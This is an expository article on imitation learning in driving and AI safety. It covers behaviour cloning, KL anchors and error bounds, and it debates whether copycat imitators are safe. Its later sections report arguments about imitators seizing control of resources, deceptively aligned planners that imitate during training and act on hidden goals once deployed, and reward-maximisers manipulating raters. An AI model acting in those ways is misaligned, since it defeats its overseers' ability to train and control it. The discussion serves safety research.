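# Learning from Expert Demonstrations: Inherited Human Bias and States the Expert Never Met

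## Background: copying an expert and guessing the rest

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns how to act from records of an expert acting, instead of from explicit rules or trial and error. The expert, or demonstrator, is often a person, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the word for any proficient agent or group of agents whose behaviour supplies the data. Engineers use imitation learning when good behaviour is easier to show than to specify, and driving is the usual example. Language models also learn by imitation, since their basic training consists of predicting text that people wrote.

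No set of records covers every situation, so the system will eventually encounter one the expert never faced and have to act on a guess about what the expert would have done.

Suppose a learner driver studies a year of recordings of her instructor's driving, which include video of the road and logs of the speed, steering and pedals. The *state* is the situation in which the driver must choose an action, as the learner observes it, such as a red light sixty metres ahead with the car doing fifty. The *action* is what the instructor did at that moment. A *demonstration* is a series of these state-action pairs in the order they happened. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The instructor has an unwritten policy, and the learner wants one like it. An *imitator* is a learned policy meant to act as the expert would.

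The instructor habitually brakes late and has never driven on black ice. A faithful copy of him will also brake late, and it will have no example to follow on black ice.

Imitating an expert has two limits well known to specialists, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a survey of self-driving systems, lists both. Imitation passes on the inaccuracies in the expert's demonstrations, and it generalises poorly to unseen scenarios. Developers still use it because, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, logs of human driving are abundant, while interactive trials of dangerous situations are not. According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), the standard recipe for systems that drive straight from camera images begins with large-scale imitation of logged human driving, then moves to fine-tuning, some of it by reinforcement learning, which is training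 by trial and reward.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes a racing simulation with patches of black ice, where friction drops to zero but the learner's camera image shows no ice. When the car rolls onto a patch, the learner observes an ordinary road, which the instructor demonstrated many times. The learner observes an unfamiliar state only a moment later, when the brake is down and the car is not slowing. In the simulation, most days have little or no ice, so a year of recordings could easily contain none.

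### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation. It fits a policy to the recordings by supervised learning, the same technique used to train a program to label photographs. Each recorded state is an input, and the expert's action in that state is the output the policy learns to predict.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the procedure. Break the demonstrations up into separate pairs and shuffle them. Start with a neural network whose parameters are random. For each pair in a small batch, look up the probability that the network gives to the action the expert actually took, and compute a loss:

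loss = −ln π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability for action a in state s. The loss is zero if the network gave the expert's action probability 1, and it grows without bound as that probability falls toward zero. Each training step adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch, and the process repeats with the next batch. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one.

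Suppose that in some state the instructor braked late nine times out of ten and early once. A policy that gives late braking a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. At 0.99 the loss is 0.47, because the one early braking is penalised so heavily. The loss is lowest at 0.9, where it is 0.33. With enough data and a flexible enough network, behaviour cloning therefore reproduces the expert's frequencies, including those of any mistakes. Santana notes that the method assumes an expert who acts optimally, while human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and jerk the controls.

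The loss has one term for each recorded pair and no others. Two policies that match in every recorded state but differ widely on black ice, which was never recorded, have the same loss, so the recordings give no reason to prefer either. What the network does on black ice depends on its architecture and on chance details of its training.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which tests an imitation-trained policy in a driving simulator, sums up the method as "record an expert, then regress its actions". The paper attributes the method's trouble to a mismatch between training and use. Training lowers the policy's error in states the expert visited, but in use the policy's own small errors carry the car into other states, where the errors can compound. A low error on held-out recordings is therefore weak evidence that the policy can drive.

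*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that a slightly conservative expert with realistic perception may be easier to learn from than a better driver. When an expert reacts to things the learner cannot perceive, the data fills with actions whose causes the learner cannot see.

### Acting where no demonstration exists

Where the recordings stop, designers have tried several ways of filling the gap:

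- The learner can generalise from similar states, and do on a strange roundabout what the instructor did on familiar ones.
- It can infer the goal behind the expert's actions and plan for that goal itself, which is hard when the expert's behaviour is biased.
- It can steer back toward the states that the expert usually occupied, for instance by training against a second network that tries to tell the learner's driving from the expert's.
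- It can seek reward while staying near the action that an imitator predicts a human would take.
- It can ask the expert.

A cloned network generalises from similar states by default. It returns a probability for every action in any state, even one the expert never met, such as ice, and its output doesn't show whether the demonstrations covered that state. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count this generalisation among the benefits of imitation, provided the new situation shares structure with the old ones.

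In goal inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, a system learns why the expert acts rather than how. A *reward function* is a numerical score for outcomes that represents what an agent wants or what its developers train it to get. A *planner* is the procedure, biased or not, by which a demonstrator turns a goal and a situation into actions. According to the same survey, goals should transfer better than habits when the dynamics of the world change, as they do on ice. The instructor's aim of stopping before the junction still makes sense there, but his way of using the pedal may not.

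### Seeking reward near the expert

Staying near a predicted human action calls for a measure of nearness, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy τ in a given state, it is

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) ln( π(a) / τ(a) )

This quantity is the average, over actions drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under π to its probability under τ. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

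The order of π and τ in the KL divergence matters. If π splits its probability evenly between two actions and τ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(π ‖ τ) is 0.51, while KL(τ ‖ π) is 0.37. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) works through the case where τ never takes some action. KL(π ‖ τ) is then infinite if π gives that action any probability, while KL(τ ‖ π) can stay finite.

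Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built the measure into game-playing programs that were meant to be strong and still play like people. They call the imitator that serves as the reference the *anchor policy*, and they have the program maximise

expected value − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where τ is now the anchor. The value of an action is the reward that the program expects to follow from it. The number λ is the *pull strength*, the weight on staying close to the anchor, set against reward. With a large λ the penalty dominates and the program plays much like the imitator. With a small one, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also explain, it goes after reward and matches the human model less closely. Not every method uses this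 order of the two distributions. The tree search that Jacob and colleagues ran for chess and Go implicitly uses the opposite one, and for their purposes they did not find the exact form critical.

For a single decision with known values, the objective has an exact solution:

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp( v(a) / λ ) / Z

Here v(a) is the value of action a, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action starts with its anchor probability, which its value then scales up or down.

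The proof is short. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from nothing more than the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only between identical distributions. Take any policy π and write out its divergence from π*, using the definition of π*:

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ τ) − (expected value) / λ + ln Z

Multiply by λ and rearrange:

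expected value − λ · KL(π ‖ τ) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the objective. On the right, λ ln Z is the same for every policy, and the other term either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. It leaves the total unchanged exactly when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Return to the junction. The anchor, cloned from the instructor, gives late braking (action A) a probability of 0.9 and early braking (action B) 0.1. Let the values be 0 for A and 1 for B, so that early braking really is better. With λ = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.9, and B's weight becomes 0.1 × e, or about 0.27. Dividing by the total gives B a probability of about 0.23. Other pull strengths give the following:

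| Pull strength λ | Factor applied to B, exp(1/λ) | Probability of A (late) | Probability of B (early) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The method can correct a bad habit copied from the expert if its value estimate is sound and the pull toward the expert's behaviour is weak enough. At λ = 1, the car still brakes late about three times in four, even though the value estimate is higher for braking early.

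If the anchor gives an action probability zero, changing λ cannot raise that probability, since zero times any factor is zero. If the instructor's habit were so regular that the anchor ruled out early braking, no value of λ, however large, would restore it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about language models, which developers commonly train for reward while keeping them close to an earlier version.

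Exact zeros are rare in practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an ordinary language model gives every permitted sequence of words some positive probability, though often one too small for the sequence to appear in any realistic number of samples. If the junction also has an action C with an anchor probability of one in a million and the same value as B, then at λ = 0.2 its probability rises to about nine in a million, which is still negligible. If its value is 3, its probability rises to 17 per cent. This kind of anchor discourages actions that people almost never take, but a high enough estimated value will override it, even if the estimate is wrong.

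Dymetman traces the formula from control theory, where Kappen and Todorov reached it separately in the 2000s, through Ziebart's 2010 work on reinforcement learning, to the fine-tuning of language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it on their own. A familiar model of human choice is a special case of the formula. If the anchor makes every action equally likely, the probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(v(a)/λ). Such an agent is *noisily rational*, meaning it chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best.

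### Random slips and systematic bias

Noisy rationality covers only random errors, such as the instructor occasionally stalling the engine or missing a gear. His late braking is a *systematic bias*, an error that recurs in the same direction. Behaviour cloning copies both kinds of error, but only the random ones are easy to remove afterwards.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that an imitator can outperform an expert whose only fault is random errors. For example, an expert with four possible actions might choose at random 40 per cent of the time and otherwise pick the best one. The expert then takes the best action 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. An imitator that samples from these frequencies is wrong 30 per cent of the time, just like the expert, while one that always takes the most likely action is never wrong.

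If a driver brakes late nine times in ten, a copy that always picks the most likely action will brake late every time.

Learning from several experts can help if their errors differ. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on online chess games, limiting each network's data to players below a certain rating, and then had the networks almost always choose the move they predicted as most likely. Networks whose data stopped at ratings of 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500, but the one whose data stopped at 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays much like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that such slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits.

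Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, isolated the effect with invented facts and simulated experts. Each expert believed the truth about a fifth of the facts and independently chosen falsehoods about the rest. A small language model that learned from a hundred of them answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. This result depends on the experts' errors being independent. People who know little about a subject often share a misconception, and then the majority is wrong. When the simulated experts shared misconceptions, the model did well only if they wrote more about what they knew than about what they didn't.

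Recordings of one instructor with one habit lack such variety, and another year of them would only give a more exact estimate of how late he brakes. We also can't tell from the recordings whether he brakes late because he misjudges distances, which would be a bias, or because he likes to save a few seconds, which would be part of his goal.

### Two kinds of unseen state

An *unseen state* is one that is absent from the demonstrations, and it may be easy or hard to handle. In chess, nearly every position is unseen once the opening is over. Zhang and colleagues report that after about move 16 most positions before the endgame occur only once in their data, yet their networks still played sensible moves, because a new position shares most of its structure with old ones. An unfamiliar roundabout is similarly close to roads in the demonstrations. Black ice is a different kind of unseen state,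 because pressing the brake no longer slows the car as it did in every recording.

Many cases fall in between, and the last experiment by Abreu and colleagues suggests how quickly performance drops there. They asked a larger model questions that required joining two facts, where no single expert had known both. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, but on the unseen combinations it scored 34 per cent, against 20 per cent for simple guessing rules. The score passed 60 per cent when the model wrote out the intermediate step first, which turned one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones.

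Nobody can break black ice down that way using recordings made on dry roads. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) found that simulated driving policies trained with some exposure to ice consistently beat policies trained on asphalt alone when the grip changed abruptly. Without that exposure, an imitator copies what the expert did in whichever demonstrated state looks most similar. If the car isn't slowing with the brake already down, that state may well be one where the instructor pressed harder. An anchor policy doesn't avoid the problem, because on ice the anchor is also a guess, and a fixed λ pulls the learner toward that guess as strongly as toward an action the expert demonstrated a thousand times.

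## The copycat proposal: an AI that does only what its user would do

Some researchers see imitation as a way to make AI safe. The simplest version is the "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses this proposal in his blog post *Against mimicry*.

A copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano considers this an exceptionally simple and robust way to rule out catastrophes. Nobody has to list the catastrophes in advance or write down what the user values.

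Christiano also thinks the obvious objections are less serious than they look. A user is not a robot, so it may be unclear what it means for her to be in the robot's situation. He suggests imagining that she operates the robot by remote control, so that her outputs have the same format as its own. She will know things that the robot's sensors don't register, but the predictor only has to estimate what she would do given the sensor readings. Its estimates will be less accurate because some of her actions will look arbitrary, like those of a driving expert who reacts to things the learner can't perceive.

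The user may also be bad at the task, since few people could steer a robot's joints by hand. Christiano suggests copying a person who has AI help. One system handles the basic motions, she combines them into sequences, and another system learns to do the same from records of her work. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he writes that such a method could go far beyond human performance, though he leaves open whether it could make full use of the available AI abilities.

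Finally, a predictor can use ordinary AI methods as tools, even though predicting a person seems a roundabout way of solving her problems. For instance, running a planning algorithm may help it forecast which plan she will follow.

### A robot that copies only the failures

Christiano's main objection is that machines and people have different abilities. A machine often can't match its user exactly, and the closest match it can manage may be useless.

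Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. She stacks them in about 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials, and in the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce her failures almost exactly.

Each trial then has one of three outcomes: a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person produces them with probabilities 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot can only divide its probability between slow stacks and collapses. Here are three ways it could do so, scored on how closely each resembles her:

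| Robot's behaviour | Chance of matching her in a trial | KL(robot ‖ person) | Judge's accuracy from one trial | Trials ending in a stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always collapses | 5% | 3.0 | 97.5% | 0% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% | 95% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% | 100% |

The judge sees one trial, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, and guesses whose it was. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, for a robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. On every one of these measures of resemblance, the robot that always fails scores at least as well as any other, and the most useful robot comes last or ties for last.

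Behaviour cloning uses the other order, KL(person ‖ robot). None of the robots here can produce the fast stack, so this divergence is infinite for all of them and can't rank them. If an engineer drops the fast-stack term from the cloning loss, only −0.05 ln(probability of a collapse) remains, which is lowest when a collapse is certain.

On every trial, the robot makes a slip that she makes one time in twenty. She wants it to stack slowly and successfully, which she has never demonstrated. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee an agent will do only what its user would, and that users shouldn't want such a guarantee anyway. The agent's behavior will depend on how the training approximates a target that the machine can't reach. A learner that copied single hand movements instead of whole trials might well end up stacking slowly.

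The same thing can happen in a video game. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a program that learns by imitation while a classifier is trained to distinguish its play from a person's. The person sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. The program then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the person.

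### Maximising, or meeting halfway

The natural response is to have the machine maximise something, even if the aim is still to imitate. It could infer the user's goal and pursue good outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Or it could choose actions that a rater would score highly for how well they reproduce the intended behaviour. Either approach would rank a slowly built stack above a collapsed one. Christiano calls this response sensible and says it was the only one researchers really understood when he wrote. But a system that maximises a rater's score may find ways to manipulate the rater, even if it still can't imitate a person.

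His alternative, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to perform the task in a way that the machine can copy. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI that learns the task, and Eva is another AI that tries to tell their work apart. Hugh must always complete the task, but he otherwise tries to make his work look like Arthur's. Training rewards Arthur when Eva mistakes its work for Hugh's.

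With the blocks, Eva would soon learn that only Hugh finishes in 3 seconds, so Hugh would slow down to 10 to avoid giving himself away. The demonstrations would then contain the behaviour he wanted all along, and Arthur could copy it. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars.

This procedure doesn't reward Arthur for the effects of its actions on the world. Only Hugh optimises for results, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. Eva gives some extra protection, because a catastrophic action would be good evidence that Hugh didn't choose it.

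But Arthur can learn only what lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way to move. More exactly, the scheme fails if Eva can sort the ways of doing a task into two sets, with Hugh unable to learn any method in one and Arthur unable to learn any in the other. Hugh also has to understand what Eva looks for, which may be hard if Eva is a large neural network. Christiano would build up from the intersection in stages, with AI assistants helping Hugh, but he is unsure how often that would work.

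### Predicting someone who plans

A copycat has trouble with situations the user never faced too, because people plan, and a list of her past responses wouldn't reveal her next plan. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that to predict what a person would do in new situations, an imitator must do much the same goal-directed thinking as that person.

The AI might learn a planner that differs from its user's. She looks ahead a limited distance and stops when a result is good enough. Training could produce a planner without those limits, or one that serves a slightly different goal. That planner might act just as she did in the recorded situations and differ only in new ones.

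There is also reason to expect an imitator to need more ability than the person it copies, because it is trained on a harder task than simulating that person. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) takes this argument from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares an imitator to an alien actress who has to predict what a human will do. Simulating a person once gives one action the person might take. But the usual training method scores the probability that the imitator gives to the person's actual action, and estimating that probability from simulations takes many runs.

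Wyeth accepts the argument, though he doesn't think it shows that the imitator would acquire long-term aims of its own. He suggests a way around it. If the person's next action were certain, one run would be enough to predict it. He would therefore give the imitator recordings of her brain activity, which would make her actions much easier to predict. As training went on, he would use older and older recordings. He would train the imitator from scratch, so that it doesn't start out much smarter than she is.

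### Cohen and Hutter's reply

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*), dispute the claim that imitation could cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one. Since training pushes the imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, they argue that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs to justify every step carefully.

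One half of this reply is stronger than the other. Nobody has taken over the world, but that may be only because nobody could. Plenty of people have sought as much power as they could get, and we have no record of what they would do with a real chance at all of it. The claim that few people would accept extinction doesn't depend on that history, and it supports the conclusion better, though it is still a claim about how people would behave in a situation nobody has been in.

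Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments for the opposite view. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger raised one of them in 2019. He argued that "achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", and that learning methods tend to favour simple explanations. An imitator might therefore model some human actions as optimal steps toward X, and then pursue X optimally when asked to act in a similar context. For many goals, the best plan could begin with seizing control of the world's resources.

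Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that a model in which people act like perfect optimisers in a few special contexts is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. They add that no human has ever planned as ruthlessly as the argument requires, even when spending hours on the wording of a paper. They expect an advanced learner to find the right explanation if it is only a small change away from a wrong one.

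This rules out the world-conquering planner fairly well, provided that its behaviour would differ from a person's somewhere in the data. It works less well against smaller errors. A planner that looks a little further ahead than the user, or gives slightly less weight to one of her concerns, may fit every recorded action, so training wouldn't correct it. Neural networks may also learn to plan in general before they learn the human limits on planning, which would matter most if developers used the system partway through training.

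Yudkowsky argues that anything able to simulate a person's reasoning from ends to means must itself have that ability, and could use it to gain control. Cohen and Hutter say this overlooks that a planning routine needs someone to give it a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects. Suppose the imitator simulates a person planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and spending money. The routine writes a list of keystrokes into memory, but the plan has no effect unless something sends the emails.

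The reply is convincing about a routine that breaks out on its own. But a copycat does whatever it predicts its user would do, so its outputs do affect the world. If it wrongly predicts that she would carry out a plan, it sends the emails. The danger then comes from a bad prediction, so safety still depends a good deal on the answer to Krueger.

One argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) on deceptive alignment, is that training might produce a network containing a planner with its own goal. The planner would imitate people well only so that training leaves it unchanged, then act on its goal once people put the network to use. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a planner would form the beliefs this strategy requires. Its only use in training is to improve predictions, and it can do that without seeing itself as part of a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment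 to the network.

They also doubt that it could protect itself. Some other part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the planner only has to approve the answer. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace the planner with something that always approves. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. The argument gets more complicated if the planner shares its parameters with the part that imitates, though they think a version of it still holds.

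Wyeth agrees with the general direction but suspects that imitation by very large neural networks is not safe by default. He notes that Cohen is more pessimistic about generalisation in a later paper. This appears to be *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which found that a KL penalty can fail to keep a reward-seeking agent close to trusted behaviour when the model it ties the agent to only predicts that behaviour. An imitator could also ask the person when it is unsure, though the copycat Christiano describes never does.

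### When the person is the problem

Even a perfect imitator is only as safe as the person it copies. If the driving instructor would panic on black ice, a perfect copy of him will panic too.

Wyeth's proposal relies on this more than Christiano's does. He hopes to use imitation learning to build an emulation, a running copy of a person's mind, without scanning the brain. Such a copy could face circumstances no human has known. Wyeth grants that running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane, though he thinks a competent scheme would avoid that. He also expects a copy to drift from its original over time unless someone takes steps to prevent it.

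Other commenters on his post worry more about power. One describes meeting a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argues that an AI perfectly faithful to such a person's values would threaten everyone. Wyeth answers that there should be many copies of different people, which could band together against the bad ones as people do now. He would also choose the first few batches carefully, partly for philosophical competence. Dai objects that a group chosen that way wouldn't represent humanity, and that power might corrupt its members anyway.

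Dai's worry is hard to answer from demonstrations because nearly everyone whose behaviour we could record lives among people who can refuse, resist or punish them. Decent conduct under those conditions is weak evidence of how they would behave if they had unchecked power.

### Copying someone who keeps learning

People also change as they learn. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, another post from 2025, Wyeth argues that a faithful simulation of a human could run faster as technology advances, which would give us a trustworthy and effectively superhuman researcher. But research takes years, and the copy would have to learn what the researcher herself would come to understand over the course of a project.

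Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, challenged Wyeth on this in an online exchange in 2025. He used the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Suppose its developers stopped training it at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, then trained an ordinary neural network on records of how AlphaZero improved from nothing to that point. Byrnes was sure that this network couldn't continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human, without further changes to its parameters. Wyeth thought that a network trained with future imitation methods could, if it had access to a simulated board and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

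Byrnes also saw a dilemma for anyone who relies on imitation for safety. If the copy can't go on learning, it will be far less useful than a person. If its developers add a separate way of learning, such as reinforcement learning, its behaviour no longer comes from imitation alone. In his example, a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind once it starts training to raise its score. Wyeth replied that he wanted methods that imitate people faithfully for longer, including the way they learn, rather than a separate objective.

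Byrnes (2026) explains in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* why it is difficult to imitate a learning process. An imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including the learning process it was watching. Real imitators are usually transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and their parameters stay fixed after training. A transformer would have to reproduce, without changing its parameters, what another system achieves by changing its own over millions of steps. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. He doesn't think they can imitate the month of study itself, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a new field.

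The best objection in the comments is that a language model can write notes to itself. Each note becomes part of what it reads next, so a long chain of notes could partly substitute for changing its parameters. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given a shelf of linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it couldn't build on them, because each concept depends on earlier ones and the model has to make sense of the whole shelf afresh every time it produces a word. His critic thinks a model might learn to write explanations that it can absorb quickly, especially with some reinforcement learning.

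Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment. The achievements of today's leading language models don't settle the question either, because their developers train them with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

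## What can be guaranteed in states without demonstrations

Theorists have tried to work out how much worse than the expert an imitator can do once it leaves the demonstrated states. Their answers range from no extra loss on a long task to a loss that grows exponentially with the task's length, mostly because they make different assumptions about the learner and the world it acts in.

### Compounding error

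Suppose a learner driver imitates her instructor on a drive that takes 100 decisions, and she picks the wrong action 1 per cent of the time. She earns a point for each decision that matches what the instructor would do. If she recovers at once from every mistake, she loses one point per mistake, or an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 point per drive.

Now suppose she can't recover. Her first mistake takes her somewhere the instructor never went, and she earns nothing for the rest of the drive. The first mistake comes at step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1), and it costs her 101 − t points. Adding this up over all 100 steps gives

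100(0.01) + 99(0.01)(0.99) + … + 1(0.01)(0.99)^99 ≈ 37

The same error rate now lowers the score by about 37 points instead of one. Specialists call this *compounding error*. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues use a sum of this kind to explain a bound that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010.

The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Write ε for the error rate and H for the number of steps. The chance that she has made a mistake by step t is at most εt, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances. After a mistake she loses at most a point a step, so her expected loss is at most

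ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2

The loss for a learner who can't recover grows with the square of H, the number of steps. At ε = 0.0001, this learner loses about 0.5 points on a 100-step drive and about 2 points on a 200-step drive. A learner who always recovers loses 0.01 and 0.02 points on the same drives.

The error rate here is how often she errs in states the instructor visits, because she is still in one when she makes her first mistake. Santana gives two reasons why the first mistake is hard to avoid. The network may be unable to represent the expert's policy exactly, and a finite set of recordings may leave out variations of the task. More recordings help only with the second problem.

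### Asking the expert during training

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy in 2011. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a loop that runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data, and retrains the policy. In the driving example, the learner drives while the instructor sits beside her and notes what he would do at each moment. If she tends to drift toward the verge, the data will soon include his corrections from there.

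How much this helps depends on how much damage one mistake does. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure the damage by μ, the most reward anyone can lose by taking one wrong action and then handing control to the expert. For a drive of H steps, with rewards of up to one point per step, the standard bound on the loss grows with H² for behaviour cloning and with μH for DAgger. If the instructor can recover from any mistake after losing only a point or two, DAgger's bound grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If a single mistake can ruin the whole drive, μ equals H and DAgger's bound is no better than behaviour cloning's.

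DAgger collects answers only in states that the learner reaches during training, so a summer of practice still yields nothing about ice. The answers also come from the same instructor, who will go on recommending that she brake late. (Some imitators keep asking for help after training, which is a different method.)

### Copying wherever possible

Rajaraman and colleagues ask what any method could achieve. They consider tasks with a finite number of states, S, in which each episode lasts H steps and the learner has N recorded episodes. Every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner's loss is the expert's expected total reward minus its own, so a learner that perfectly copies a driver who brakes late has a loss of zero.

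The simplest learner copies the expert in every state that the recordings cover at that step and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, this learner loses at most on the order of SH²/N.

Suppose the expert occupies a state with probability p at a given step. All N recordings miss that state with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance of meeting an uncovered state. With 100 recordings, a state with p = 0.5 adds practically nothing because the recordings almost certainly cover it, and a state with p = 0.0001 adds only about 0.0001 because it rarely comes up. The largest contribution, about 0.0037, comes from a state with p near 1/N. In general, no state adds more than about 0.37/N, so all S states together add less than S/N. Substituting S/N for ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound gives SH²/N.

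An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy, since the recordings contain only samples of what the expert might do. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues analyse MIMIC-EMP, a method that plays each action as often as the expert did in the same state in the recordings, and picks at random in states the recordings don't cover. Its loss is at most of order SH² log(N)/N.

The proof compares two imaginary learners. The first puts the recordings in order and, in each state, takes the action the expert took in the first recording that reached it. Averaged over the possible sets of recordings, it earns the same reward as MIMIC-EMP. The second does the same in covered states but gets a fresh action from the expert in uncovered ones, so on average it earns the same reward as the expert. The two learners differ only in episodes that reach an uncovered state. The probability of such an episode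 is of order SH log(N)/N, and their rewards in it differ by at most H.

No method can do better than SH²/N in the worst case, apart from constant factors. In an earlier example by Ross and Bagnell, a learner with error rate ε loses on the order of εH², but behaviour cloning can copy the expert perfectly from a single recording. In a harder example by Rajaraman and colleagues, the expert's action leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the episode. All but one of the states outside the dead end are rare, each drawn with probability 1/(N + 1), so the recordings miss a good share of them.

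In a state that does not appear in the demonstrations, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, and data from other states does not help. It has to guess, and a wrong guess loses all the remaining reward.

The limit holds even for a learner that can question the expert throughout N training episodes. If it ignores the expert's answer, it enters the dead end and learns nothing more from that episode. It does best by always following the expert's answer, which leaves it with N ordinary demonstrations. DAgger has no advantage here because the learner cannot recover from any mistake.

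### Steering back with known dynamics

A learner that knows the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action, can do better. A good simulator would supply this knowledge. For this case Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method called MIMIC-MD, which assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state at the same step:

1. Split the recordings at random into two halves.
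2. Copy the expert exactly wherever the first half covers the state. Many policies do this, and they differ only in the uncovered states.
3. In the second half, find the episodes that enter a state missing from the first half. From that point on, count how often the expert was in each state and took each action at each step.
4. For each candidate policy, use the dynamics to calculate how often it would be in those states and take those actions after leaving the covered states.
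5. Choose the candidate with the smallest total difference from the expert's figures.

The first half can't supply the figures in step 3, since none of its own episodes ever enters a state it doesn't cover.

MIMIC-MD's loss is at most of order SH^1.5/N, or H√(S/N) if that is smaller. The first bound holds because the method has little to estimate. By step t, the chance of having entered an uncovered state is at most about St/N. Estimating from N recordings how a probability of that size spreads over S states gives a total error of about √(S/N × St/N), which is S√t/N. Summing this over H steps gives SH^1.5/N. A method that matched the expert's figures in all states, covered or not, would have to estimate much more, and its error would shrink only as 1/√N.

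With 1,000 states and 100 steps, and ignoring constant factors, the bound for plain copying falls to one point with about ten million recordings, and the bound for MIMIC-MD does so with about one million.

A learner using this method doesn't need to know what the expert wants. If she runs onto the verge, she steers back to the road because the instructor's recordings show that his car usually ends up there. She also inherits his biases. If he brakes late and his car usually ends up a metre over the stop line, she will try to end up there too.

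The method also needs the second half to contain episodes that left the covered states. Without them, every candidate gets the same score, and the choice is arbitrary.

### Assuming that the expert is optimal

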